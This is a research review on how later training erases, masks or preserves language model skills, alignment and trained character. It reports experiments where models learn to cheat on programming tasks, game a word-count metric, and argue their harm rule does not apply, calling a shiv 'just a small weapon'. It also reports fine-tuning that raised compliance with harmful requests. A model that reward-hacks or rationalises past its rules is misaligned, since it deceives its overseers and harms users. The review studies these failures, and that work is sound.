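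Ordinary policy-gradient training can narrow the range of solutions a model uses, even when they are equally good. Suppose a model uses one correct method 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, and fails the other half of the time. The gradient on each method's raw score is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the gradient is $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ for the first method and $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ for the second. If nothing else changes these scores, the second method's share falls from 10% to about 1% by the time failures have dropped to 0.1%. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces the first more because the model uses it more often.

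The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers restricted updates to problems on which none of eight attempts had succeeded, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose above the base model's. Updates on problems with more successes could lower it. The losses therefore seem to come largely from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

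*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise reports that easy problems benefit when a model concentrates on its best solutions, whereas problems at the edge of its ability need variety. But it agrees with Yue and colleagues that, without outside exploration, this training mainly redistributes probability among solutions the model can already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite for training that follows a planned progression of problems.

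By 2026 few researchers disputed the narrowing. *Rebellious Student* (2026) calls it widely observed and lists many attempts to prevent it. Researchers still disagree about whether it is a limit of reinforcement learning or a result of how developers usually run it. Evidence from individual problems favours the second view, at least for modest gains, because a model can acquire some new solutions even while its total number of solutions falls.

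A loss of diversity in a model's output doesn't show that a mechanism has eroded. If the model's success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts drops from 92% to about 2.5%. The circuits behind the rare solution could still be intact. Researchers could test this by giving the model the first few lines of a solution it no longer produces and checking whether it can finish.

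## What later training on other data erases, hides or leaves alone

If a developer fine-tunes a finished language model on medical questions and includes no mathematics, the model's mathematical skill doesn't count towards the new loss, however much it counted towards the old one. Bordt and colleagues found that new data seems to cause more forgetting of particular pieces of text than weight decay does. The effect on broader skills is harder to predict. Some barely change during fine-tuning, while others collapse and then come back after a small repair.

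### How new training overwrites an old skill

Two parameters are enough to produce catastrophic forgetting. Take a network, constructed here as an illustration, whose output is

$$y=a+b\,c$$

The input $c$ is 1 for an old kind of question, whose right answer is 2, and 0 for a new kind, whose right answer is 3. Training on old questions has left the network at $a=1$ and $b=1$, where it answers them correctly. If training then switches to new questions, the gradient acts only on $a$ and moves it from 1 to 3, so the network's answer to old questions rises from 2 to 4.

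The network could have learned to answer both kinds of question, since $a=3$ and $b=-1$ give the right answer to each. But only old questions produce a gradient on $b$, and training no longer includes them. Larger networks forget in the same way. New gradients change parameters that old skills also use, and without the old data, no gradient corrects the damage.

The damage starts slowly. For one training step of size $\eta$ on the new data, the old loss changes by approximately

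$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}^{\top}g_{\text{new}}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_{\text{new}}^{\top}H_{\text{old}}\,g_{\text{new}}$$

where $g$ stands for a gradient and $H_{\text{old}}$ for the curvature of the old loss. When the network knows the old skill well, $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero and only the curvature term remains. In the example, with a squared-error loss of $\tfrac12(y-2)^2$, moving $a$ by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.005, and moving it by 2 raises it by 2. Twenty times the distance does four hundred times the damage, which is why a short or gentle fine-tune can leave old skills nearly intact.

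Researchers have known since the 1980s that training a network on new data can erase what it learned before. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) trace work on the problem to a 1989 paper by Michael McCloskey and N. J. Cohen, who argued that a network stores each memory across many shared parameters, so any update that helps one memory disturbs others. Later researchers tried replay, which mixes old training data into the new, and penalties for changing parameters that matter to old tasks. The best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017.

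A penalty of this kind replaces the missing pull, but it can keep the network from reaching the solution that works for both tasks. In the two-parameter network, $a$ and $b$ affect the old answer equally, so the penalty resists changes to both equally. If the penalty is as strong as the pull from the new questions, the network settles at $a=2$ and $b=1$. It then answers 3 to old questions and 2 to new ones, each wrong by 1. Averaging the parameters from before and after the new training gives the same result.

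### What fine-tuning damages in language models

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, measured forgetting in seven instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. They trained the models further on legal or medical material, using either supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples or direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 126,000 examples. DPO shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They then used 28 existing benchmarks to compare each model with the same model before this training.

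Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage. In a comparison with matched training conditions, performance fell by 12.7% on average with supervised fine-tuning and by 2.7% with DPO. The damage also varied greatly between model families, as these results after supervised training on legal material show:

| Behaviour | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.1% | −2.9% |
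| Covering the relevant points | −14.1% | −0.9% | −18.5% |
| Length of responses | −35.8% | −3.4% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −6.9% | −46.5% |

Tests of knowledge can miss such changes. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

Some of these changes probably come from new examples that contradict the old behaviour. If the legal examples contained short, plain answers, long, formatted responses would have counted as wrong during training. The decline in other languages looks more like damage to a behaviour that the new examples didn't cover.

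Reading comprehension and faithfulness to sources changed little, while default habits changed a great deal. This would fit the idea that skills trained more heavily earlier on last longer, since models practise comprehension throughout pre-training and learn formatting habits late. But Thede and colleagues didn't measure how much earlier training each behaviour had received. Scores in mathematics and programming also fell for Llama and Gemma, and larger models did not consistently forget less.

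The researchers also tried to limit the damage by replacing the legal examples with general ones, which helped some abilities and harmed others. They then tried averaging the old and new parameters, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts each change to a small number of patterns. Both reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the improvement in legal skills, much as averaging does in the two-parameter network.

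### Whether a larger share of past training protects a behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that heavier earlier training does protect a behaviour. They claim that under further fine-tuning, a language model keeps what it learned from a larger dataset better than what it learned from a smaller one, a property they call elasticity. Pre-training uses far more text than alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Further fine-tuning should therefore undo the alignment first and return the model to something like its pre-trained behaviour.

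Their theorem treats a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the large dataset, $D_2$ the small one and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two. With $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, the theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

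where both rates are positive and $\Theta$ means "equal up to constant factors". If the large dataset is a thousand times the size of the small one, adding new data worsens compression of the small one roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

A similar rule holds in the earlier one-parameter model. At the balance point, a small extra push $f$ against a behaviour raises its loss per example by roughly $f/w$. A push of 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.007 when $w$ is 0.1, 0.0008 when $w$ is 1, and 0.00008 when $w$ is 10. The rise is smaller for a heavy behaviour because even a tiny error on each example creates enough pull to balance the push.

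This protection lasts only while the behaviour's examples are still in the training data. The theorem has the same restriction because it describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas an ordinary fine-tune uses only $D_3$. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that pre-trained behaviour outlasts alignment when the stages run in sequence, and the support for that claim comes from the experiments.

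Ji and colleagues tested for resistance, the tendency of a pre-trained model to stay as it is. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion to 13 billion parameters and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on responses generated by later ones (forward) and later versions on responses generated by earlier ones (backward). Across three datasets and three models, the training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. They conclude that going back is easier than going forward. However, the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to nearly 0.1, and the two directions used different target texts. If earlier versions produce more predictable responses, that alone would lower the backward loss.

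The other experiments tested for rebound. The researchers first trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the initial examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the second stage and ended up lower than those of models trained on fewer. The initial decline, which later slowed, was faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

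Within fine-tuning, then, ten times as many examples gave a behaviour no extra protection and seemed to make it more fragile. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a model with more positive training is further from its pre-trained state, so it returns faster, then slows down as it gets close. But the negative examples directly trained the opposite behaviour, and scores would also level off once the models had learned it, so the results don't clearly distinguish a return to pre-training from ordinary learning of something new. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a particular statistical form for the data, and that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pre-training and alignment.

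Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, because their new data did not oppose the old behaviour. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless instruction examples, chosen either at random or by the size of the gradient each produced. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

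| Training examples | Qwen complied | Llama complied |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients also left the models' outputs closest to those of the pre-trained versions and furthest from those of the aligned ones, as elasticity predicts. Many of these examples required a very short answer where the aligned model would have written a long one, so they contradicted its usual style even though they had nothing to do with safety.

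The output differences were small, and one model moved back much less than the other. By the researchers' measure, the outputs of the Llama model trained on large gradients were still about four times closer to those of the aligned version than to those of the pre-trained one. The researchers also checked whether large gradients point back towards the pre-trained parameters. They found a weak tendency in the last layer, in different components for the two models, and none in the middle layers. They call this evidence preliminary.

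### Longer pre-training can make a model more fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pre-training can make a model's abilities easier to damage in later training. They gave the same instruction training to copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pre-training. Before the instruction training, copies with more pre-training were better. Afterwards, a copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. Its overall performance was about the same as that of a copy pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion.

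All the copies came from a single run, so each had stopped at a different learning rate, which might have caused the difference. The researchers therefore trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering every model's learning rate to zero by the end. They then either added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters or fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. The more pre-training a model had, the more its predictions of ordinary web text got worse.

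This sensitivity competes with the improvement from pre-training itself. With invented numbers, suppose that longer pre-training lowers a model's error from 30 to 25 and then to 23, but raises its sensitivity from 1 to 4 and then to 9. If the error after a disturbance is the original error plus sensitivity times the size of the disturbance, the results are:

| Size of disturbance | Short pre-training | Medium pre-training | Long pre-training |
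|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.1 | 25.4 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 32 | 33 | 41 |

In their small models, Springer and colleagues found that the model with the longest pre-training was still the best after a small disturbance but the worst after a large one. With stronger noise or higher learning rates, extra pre-training became harmful sooner. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

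A difference in training stage may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the work on drift, in which long training moved networks towards flatter solutions that small changes disturb less. Ratzon and colleagues' networks had already solved their task, while Springer and colleagues' models were still improving on new text. Springer and colleagues show in a simplified linear model that learning additional features one after another increases sensitivity. Continued learning could therefore make a network more fragile, even if noise would move it towards a flatter solution once there was nothing left to learn.

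Fragility could also explain the rebound that Ji and colleagues reported. They found that alignment faded faster at first in versions of TinyLlama, another small open model, with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training than in versions with 2 trillion. They attribute this to a stronger pull from the pre-trained behaviour. But if longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters, the same amount of fine-tuning would damage the alignment faster even without such a pull. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure the loss of both aligned and pre-trained behaviour in the same models. Under either explanation, the amount of earlier training on a behaviour is a poor guide to whether it survives once training on that data stops.

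### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

A supervised example can require an answer that the model would almost never have given. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, so it usually increases the frequency of answers the model already gives some of the time. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 40% of the time, correctly in a terse style 0.1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. A supervised example in the terse style pushes it towards giving the terse answer every time. If it is instead rewarded for correctness, it can earn the maximum reward by answering correctly in its usual style more often.

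The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved. If the new model always gives a single answer, to which the old model gave probability $p$, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$, or about 6.9 for the terse answer and 0.9 for the usual one. The model learns to answer correctly either way, but learning the terse, supervised answer requires a much larger change. Bach and colleagues found that the examples that conflicted most with a model's usual answers did the most damage, which supports a link between larger required changes and forgetting.

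The training signal disappears once every attempt succeeds, which also limits the change, as does any KL penalty. But a small change in the outputs for the training questions doesn't guarantee a small change elsewhere.

Thede and colleagues trained medium-sized models with GRPO and found about as little forgetting on average as with DPO, though GRPO harmed instruction following more in some models. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of responses instead of the model's own attempts, so learning from its own attempts can't be the only reason a model forgets less. DPO's objective also discourages large departures from the starting model, which may matter as much.

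### How much old data is enough

Mixing old questions back into training restores the gradient that was missing. In the two-parameter network, suppose that training on new questions also includes old ones, with a weight $\varepsilon$ relative to the new. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error on old questions behaves as follows:

| Relative weight of old questions | Largest error | Steps for the error to halve afterwards |
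|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Never |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 77 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 18 |

Any amount of replay eventually brings the network to $a=3$ and $b=-1$, where both answers are right. But with a replay weight of 0.01, the old answer first gets almost as bad as it would with no replay, and then takes thousands of steps to recover. A small share of old data can therefore be nearly useless in a short training run, even if it would be enough in a long one.

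That holds only if one set of parameters can fit both kinds of data. If the old and new data give different answers to exactly the same question, replay can only produce a compromise.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) studied small networks that had to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct in 144 situations. In 60 of these, people never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks first trained for 20,000 rounds in this human environment, about 139 per situation, and then for 3,000 rounds in a sandbox that always rewarded completing the task, about 21 per situation. After every round, the networks trained on a small batch drawn either from the newest observation alone or from their whole history.

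Without replay, networks trained to predict which action would be rewarded broke the rule more than 99% of the time after an average of 3.5 sandbox rounds per situation. With full replay, the same kind of network broke it 12% of the time after all 21 rounds. That roughly matched the share of its history that had rewarded the task, which by then was 21 of the 160 observations for each situation, or 13%. Its violation rate would presumably keep rising in a longer sandbox.

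The replay also used mostly old data, with about 87% of the history still coming from the human environment at the end of the sandbox. The experiment shows that a network can resist new training when most of its training data are old, but not that a small share of old data would have been enough.

Other networks in the study learned to repeat whichever of their own actions earned a reward. With full replay, they kept following the rule throughout the sandbox. Without it, they always broke the rule after about ten sandbox rounds per situation. How long a behaviour lasts can therefore depend on what the network is learning to do as well as on the mixture of data.

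Replay preserves unwanted behaviour in the same way. Brennan and colleagues trained networks in the sandbox first, for about 14 rounds per situation, and then in the human environment. A network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds in the human environment, while one without replay broke it less than 10% of the time within about 30 rounds.

For replay to work, the old data have to exercise the behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Adding just any general material doesn't have the same effect. Half of the supervised examples in Thede and colleagues' legal and medical training were already general, and the models still forgot a great deal. In the two-parameter network, only questions with $c=1$ repair $b$, however many others the training includes.

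### Recovering what seems lost

The masking view predicts that many lost behaviours should be easy to restore. Abro and Tahir tested a repair that needs no training. They fine-tuned two models with 3 billion to 4 billion parameters on seven tasks each, then tested all 14 resulting models on nine benchmarks outside those tasks. In 13 of the 14, the score on at least one benchmark fell by 3 percentage points or more. There were 30 such declines in total, and 55 improvements of at least 3 points. The worst decline was in Qwen3.5-4B, whose accuracy on the school mathematics of GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions.

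The repair method takes the difference between the fine-tuned and original parameters, one weight matrix at a time:

$$\Delta=W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

Singular value decomposition splits $\Delta$, the change fine-tuning made to the parameters, into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. A matrix of random noise has many patterns of moderate strength and none above a predictable limit. Abro and Tahir assume that the useful part of fine-tuning consists of a few strong patterns and that most of the damage comes from the many weak ones. They delete every pattern weaker than a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength, and add the rest back to the original parameters.

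The repair reversed 81% of the damage on average. The models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new task and 73% of the incidental improvements on other benchmarks. In the mathematics example, the repair recovered 88% of the loss, which would bring accuracy back to about 82%. A simpler method that takes a weighted average of the old and new parameters reversed nearly as much damage, 76%, but kept only 56% of the incidental improvements.

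The repair also restored some of the effects of safety training, although Abro and Tahir used no safety data. Training on a common-sense reasoning test had lowered one Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%.

These results show that a model can learn a new task without most of the damage that accompanied it, at least in models of this size. They don't show that the old abilities were still present in the fine-tuned model, because the method builds the repaired model from a copy of the original and could restore an ability that fine-tuning had erased completely.

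The collapse in mathematics looks more like masking than erasure. A model that has learned to answer medical questions in a few words might answer a mathematics problem just as briefly and get it wrong, even if it could still solve the problem step by step. Abro and Tahir's scores don't show whether this happened, but prompting the damaged model with the first lines of a solution could.

Thede and colleagues provide evidence that models can recover lost abilities without returning to their old parameters. When they gave their models DPO training after supervised fine-tuning, Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Its coverage of relevant points went from 14.1% below the starting level to 4.8% above it. But the DPO data contained 126,000 examples, more than enough to teach some habits from scratch, so it isn't clear that a little training would have produced the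 same recovery.

If later training has only masked a skill, the model should relearn it with less training than a similar model that never had it would need. Testing for masking therefore requires comparing the two. If a fine-tuned model relearns an old skill in 50 steps, the skill may have survived, or the model may learn all skills of that kind quickly. If the similar model takes 2,000 steps to learn the same skill, something useful has remained in the fine-tuned model, though possibly only parts of the old mechanism. The recovered behaviour might also be narrower than before, so tests should include inputs unlike those used to retrain it.

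A failed attempt to recover a skill is also weak evidence that it was erased. The mechanism might still exist without being activated by the chosen prompts and examples. Erasure would be much more likely if repeated attempts failed even with about as much training as it takes to learn the skill from scratch.

### When training switches back and forth

Developers often alternate between kinds of training, partly to prevent forgetting. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a forum post from 2026, describes three possible results. The model may find a single solution that works for every kind of training. It may learn separate solutions and switch between them depending on the situation. Or each phase may overwrite the last, which the post calls strategy churn. The result should depend on how easily the model can tell the kinds of training apart and how much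 they reward the same skills.

The two-parameter network can produce all three outcomes. If old and new questions both have the answer 3, alternating between them leads to $a=3$ and $b=0$, a shared solution that doesn't depend on $c$. If the old answer is 2, the new answer is 3, and $c$ differs between the questions, the network's output has to depend on $c$. If the answers differ but $c$ isn't available to the network, its output changes to 2 in every old phase and to 3 in every new one, without converging.

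A commenter on the post doubted that a model trained on one kind of data and then another would learn to choose between two solutions. During each phase, one solution is always right, so nothing rewards telling the situations apart. The commenter thought the phases would have to overlap or repeat. The post's author replied that they meant repeated switching, such as alternating supervised and reinforcement phases.

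The two-parameter network behaves as the commenter expected. In the first new phase, $b$ doesn't change, and the old answer becomes wrong by 2. Training on the old questions again lowers both parameters by 1, to $a=2$ and $b=0$. The next new phase raises $a$ back to 3, but the old answer is now wrong by only 1. Each further cycle halves this error, so the network gradually learns to give both answers, although each new phase still makes the old answer less accurate.

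A drawback of the conditional solution is that a model that behaves differently in different kinds of training may also behave differently in testing than in use. The post suggests that developers can encourage a shared solution by making the demands of different training phases consistent, but it reports no experiments.

*Temporal Task Diversity*, a 2026 workshop paper mentioned in the comments, reports an experiment on part of the question. The researchers trained small transformers on the linear-rule task that Carroll and colleagues used, but changed the set of rules during training. Some networks kept memorising the latest rules, while others learned the general method that works for past and future rules alike. One of the researchers commented under the post that continued memorising was more likely when the rules changed slowly.

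Carroll and colleagues' networks drifted towards a specialised method when the set of rules was fixed and small enough. If the rules keep changing, that method loses much of its advantage, because what it has stored soon goes out of date. Later training on different data can therefore keep a broad behaviour from narrowing, if the data change quickly and the behaviour is useful for all of them.

The researcher was unsure exactly what decides the outcome. One idea is that a network effectively trains on a window of recent rules, and generalises when the window contains too many to memorise. But if a single rule changes slightly, the network might update its stored copy and lose the old version, so the window would never fill up. The experiment varied only the rules and did not test a case in which the network could recognise which phase it was in, so it doesn't show when repeated switching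 in a language model would produce a conditional solution.

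## Trained character and preferences under later reinforcement learning

Developers also use character training to teach language models particular values, rules and preferences, which they often write down in a document called a constitution. They often follow this with further reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where the reward depends on whether the code works. This reward may not reinforce the trained traits, and sometimes it favours behaviour that goes against them.

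### Five rules, including one about cheese

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught five rules to gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The model had neither of the last two preferences before this training, so later changes in them are easy to see.

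The character training had three stages. The model first trained on 25 million tokens of invented documents about an assistant that follows the rules. It then trained on about 5,100 question-and-answer examples. About 2,050 of these concerned the rules, and the rest were mathematics and programming problems. The last stage was 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which another language model checked each answer against the constitution.

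The researchers wrote three versions of the constitution. In one, they gave no reason for the rules. In another, they told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. In the third, they derived the other four rules from loyalty to America, presenting the cheeses, for example, as a way to support American dairies.

To measure the two preferences, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to choose between a cheese from the preferred list and one from the disliked list, or between an American company and a foreign one. By the end of character training, every version of the model almost always chose the preferred cheese and the American company.

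### A preference that erodes without opposition

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding them for breaking a rule in some runs and using other runs as controls. One set of eight control runs used ordinary chat requests, borderline requests, and harmful requests that the model was supposed to refuse. Afterwards the models still chose the listed cheese 90.0% to 99.7% of the time, but they chose the American company only 18.8% to 89.0% of the time.

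Part of that wide range comes from the starting points, because half the runs began before the last stage of character training, when the preference for American companies was weaker. A second control avoids this problem by starting with two fully trained models, which had almost always chosen the American company. After 50 steps of training on fixing bugs in ordinary software, one model chose it 59.5% of the time and the other 77.0%. Each model had only one run, but nothing in bug-fixing rewards a model for favouring foreign companies.

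In four of the eight chat runs, the judge still rewarded answers that followed the constitution, but the preference for American companies ended at between 18.8% and 52.3%. This is probably because few of the prompts raised a question of national interest. On the others, the judge would mark the America rule as not applicable, so the reward would be the same whether or not the model still held the preference.

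Weight decay is far too slow to have caused the loss of the preference. With a typical decay strength of 0.1 and the learning rate from the last stage of character training, it would shrink the parameters by about 0.02% in 60 steps. The new training must have changed parameters that the preference relied on. But the new training put little pressure on the model to keep either preference, so the lack of such pressure doesn't explain why one lasted and the other didn't.

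### Why the cheeses may have lasted longer

The experiments don't settle this, and the explanations that follow are guesses. The cheese test may have matched the training more closely than the company test did. The constitution names the same twelve cheeses that the test used. It names no companies for the model to prefer, so the model had to recognise which of two companies was American and then apply a general rule. The researchers had also filtered out training questions that needed outside facts, and the filter's instructions gave comparisons of companies and products as an example. The cheese test may therefore have measured recall of something close to a memorised list, while the company test measured how far a rule extended beyond its training examples.

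On company questions, the trained preference may also compete with a stronger habit. A model asked which of two suppliers a business should use would normally compare their products, and training on helpful chat could strengthen that habit. Answers that chose neither company counted against the preference, so a return to balanced comparisons would lower the score. This guess fits the chat runs better than the bug-fixing runs, in which the model gave no business advice.

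The preference for America may have been weaker to begin with. Khursheed and colleagues also trained a model on a constitution without the harm rule. After the second stage of character training, it chose the listed cheese 97.8% of the time and the American company 69.2% of the time. If we treat these rates as the probabilities of a single choice, the margins in the earlier one-parameter model are about 3.8 and 0.8. A push of 2 against both would lower the first rate to 86% and the second to 23%. By the end of character training both rates were close to 100%, but the margins could still have differed greatly, because rates that high barely change as the margin grows.

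Models trained with the third version of the constitution said, when asked, that they preferred the cheeses out of loyalty to America. If that were the reason, their preferences for the cheeses and for America should have declined together. In the chat runs with the constitution reward, however, these models chose the American company at most 52.3% of the time and the listed cheese at least 90% of the time. Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which several values become special cases of a broader one, doesn't seem to describe what happened here, since the models could give the broader value as a reason without depending on it.

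The cheese preference can erode too. Two copies of one model went through reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on programming tasks. Afterwards, one chose the listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions, while the other chose it on only 46.4%. Small differences between runs can therefore matter as much as differences between traits.

### Rules kept in words but narrowed in application

In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written in a specific format and penalised them for answering the same requests written plainly. Before this training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of the requests in that format, compared with 8.1% for the original gpt-oss-20b.

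| Training steps | Harmful answers, character-trained models | Harmful answers, original model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 82% |
| 120 | 85% to 91% | 92% |

Character training slowed the change but barely affected the end result. The slowdown didn't depend on the harm rule, because the model trained without that rule changed about as slowly.

The models' reasoning before answering still differed. By step 120, the character-trained models argued in 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One called a shiv "just a small weapon". Another noted that its fifth rule forbade serious harm, but concluded that using stolen credit cards was allowed because it was non-lethal.

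The models still cited the rule and still refused most harmful requests written plainly, but they had stopped applying it to requests in the rewarded format. Asking them to state their rules would not have revealed this change.

This resembles narrowing, but in the earlier cases a behaviour stopped working on inputs that training no longer covered, whereas here training covered the exceptions and rewarded the model for making them. Training also penalised harmful answers to plain requests, so the harm rule still applied to half of the harmful examples. The policy that earned the most reward kept the rule and added an exception, which is roughly what the models learned.

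It is less clear whether the argument for the exception causes the harmful answer. The second stage of character training taught the models to consult the constitution before they answered. They may have kept that habit through later training while their decisions came to depend mainly on the format of the request, much as the loan model kept writing financial analyses after nationality came to determine its decisions.

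To test whether the models could still use the rule, the researchers started the reasoning with a sentence about checking the constitution and, for comparison, with one that only restated the problem. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 cases. In 524 of these, the model refused only after the sentence about the constitution, and in the other 153 only after the neutral one. What the model writes about its rules can therefore change its answer, but in most cases it didn't. Putting the whole constitution in the prompt also reduced harmful answers in all 12 models tested, though most of the effect of the training remained.

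Li and colleagues (2026) found that models are less likely to reinterpret their rules when a constitution explains the values behind them. Khursheed and colleagues cite this work but found no such advantage with their own three constitutions. Models that had learned reasons for the harm rule argued their way around it about as often as models that had learned only the rule. But each constitution had only one run of character training, and loyalty to one country is an unusual reason for avoiding harm.

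### Traits outside the rewarded behaviour

The rule against gaming an evaluation also partly survived. The reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating on programming tasks taught the character-trained models to cheat on new programming tasks. But on a set of mostly written tasks, they cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same training. In one of these tasks, the model has to write a thank-you note and is told that its score will depend on how often it uses phrases like "grateful".

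The researchers also tried replay, mixing questions about the constitution into this training so that they made up about a quarter of the text the model produced at each step. Afterwards, two models cheated on 26% and 24% of the mostly written tasks, compared with 37% for both when ordinary chat replaced the questions. The questions didn't reduce cheating in programming, although some of them dealt with gaming a metric. Replay seems to have protected the rule mainly in settings similar to the replayed questions.

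On a test of how often a model contradicts what it believes, lying fell during the first two stages of character training, then returned close to its original rate during the third, even though the judge was checking for honesty. A rule can thus lose some of its effect on new questions while training still rewards the model for following it on others. Later training on ordinary bug-fixing raised the lying rate from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in another.

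All these results come from one medium-sized model, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The runs that rewarded rule-breaking were also deliberately artificial.

### Beneficial traits and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) worked at a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and the other 95% to standard training. The model was trained on the traits in realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and education, each with its own criteria for reward.

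On 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, this model did better than one that had the same amount of entirely standard training. The researchers had not trained either model on these tests. The gain depended on what the training rewarded. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten tests in that comparison.

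They then fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can also make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. The table shows how far scores fell, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Test | Fall in a model from before reinforcement learning | Fall in the model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
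| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The bad medical training damaged both models' medical answers, by nearly the same amount on the first test. The main difference is that the damage stayed mostly within medicine in the model with trait training but spread further in the other.

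The comparison doesn't show that the trait training was responsible. The other model came from before reinforcement learning, so it lacked both the trait data and the standard training that made up the other 95% of that stage. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any reinforcement learning, in large amounts, might make aligned behaviour harder to dislodge. To test whether the trait data mattered, they would have to apply the same harmful fine-tuning to the model whose reinforcement learning was entirely standard, which they used as the comparison in most of their other experiments.

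They did use that model to test resistance to harmful prompts. A prompt telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144 in the standard model, but only from 0.455 to about 0.336 in the model with trait training. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both about equally. This is better evidence that the trait data themselves made a difference, but a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so this test can't show how well the traits withstand further training.

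### Earlier goals that hold back later ones

When reinforcement learning follows character training, what the model has already learned can affect what it learns next. Brown and Young (2026) studied this effect in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using small networks that moved through mazes. In each stage of training, a network earned a reward for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some networks had one stage and others had two with different objects, for a total of 108 training sequences in the main analysis.

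To measure each network's learned preferences, the researchers placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes new to the network. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of the pairs to fit a single score for each object, and these scores correctly predicted which object a network would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

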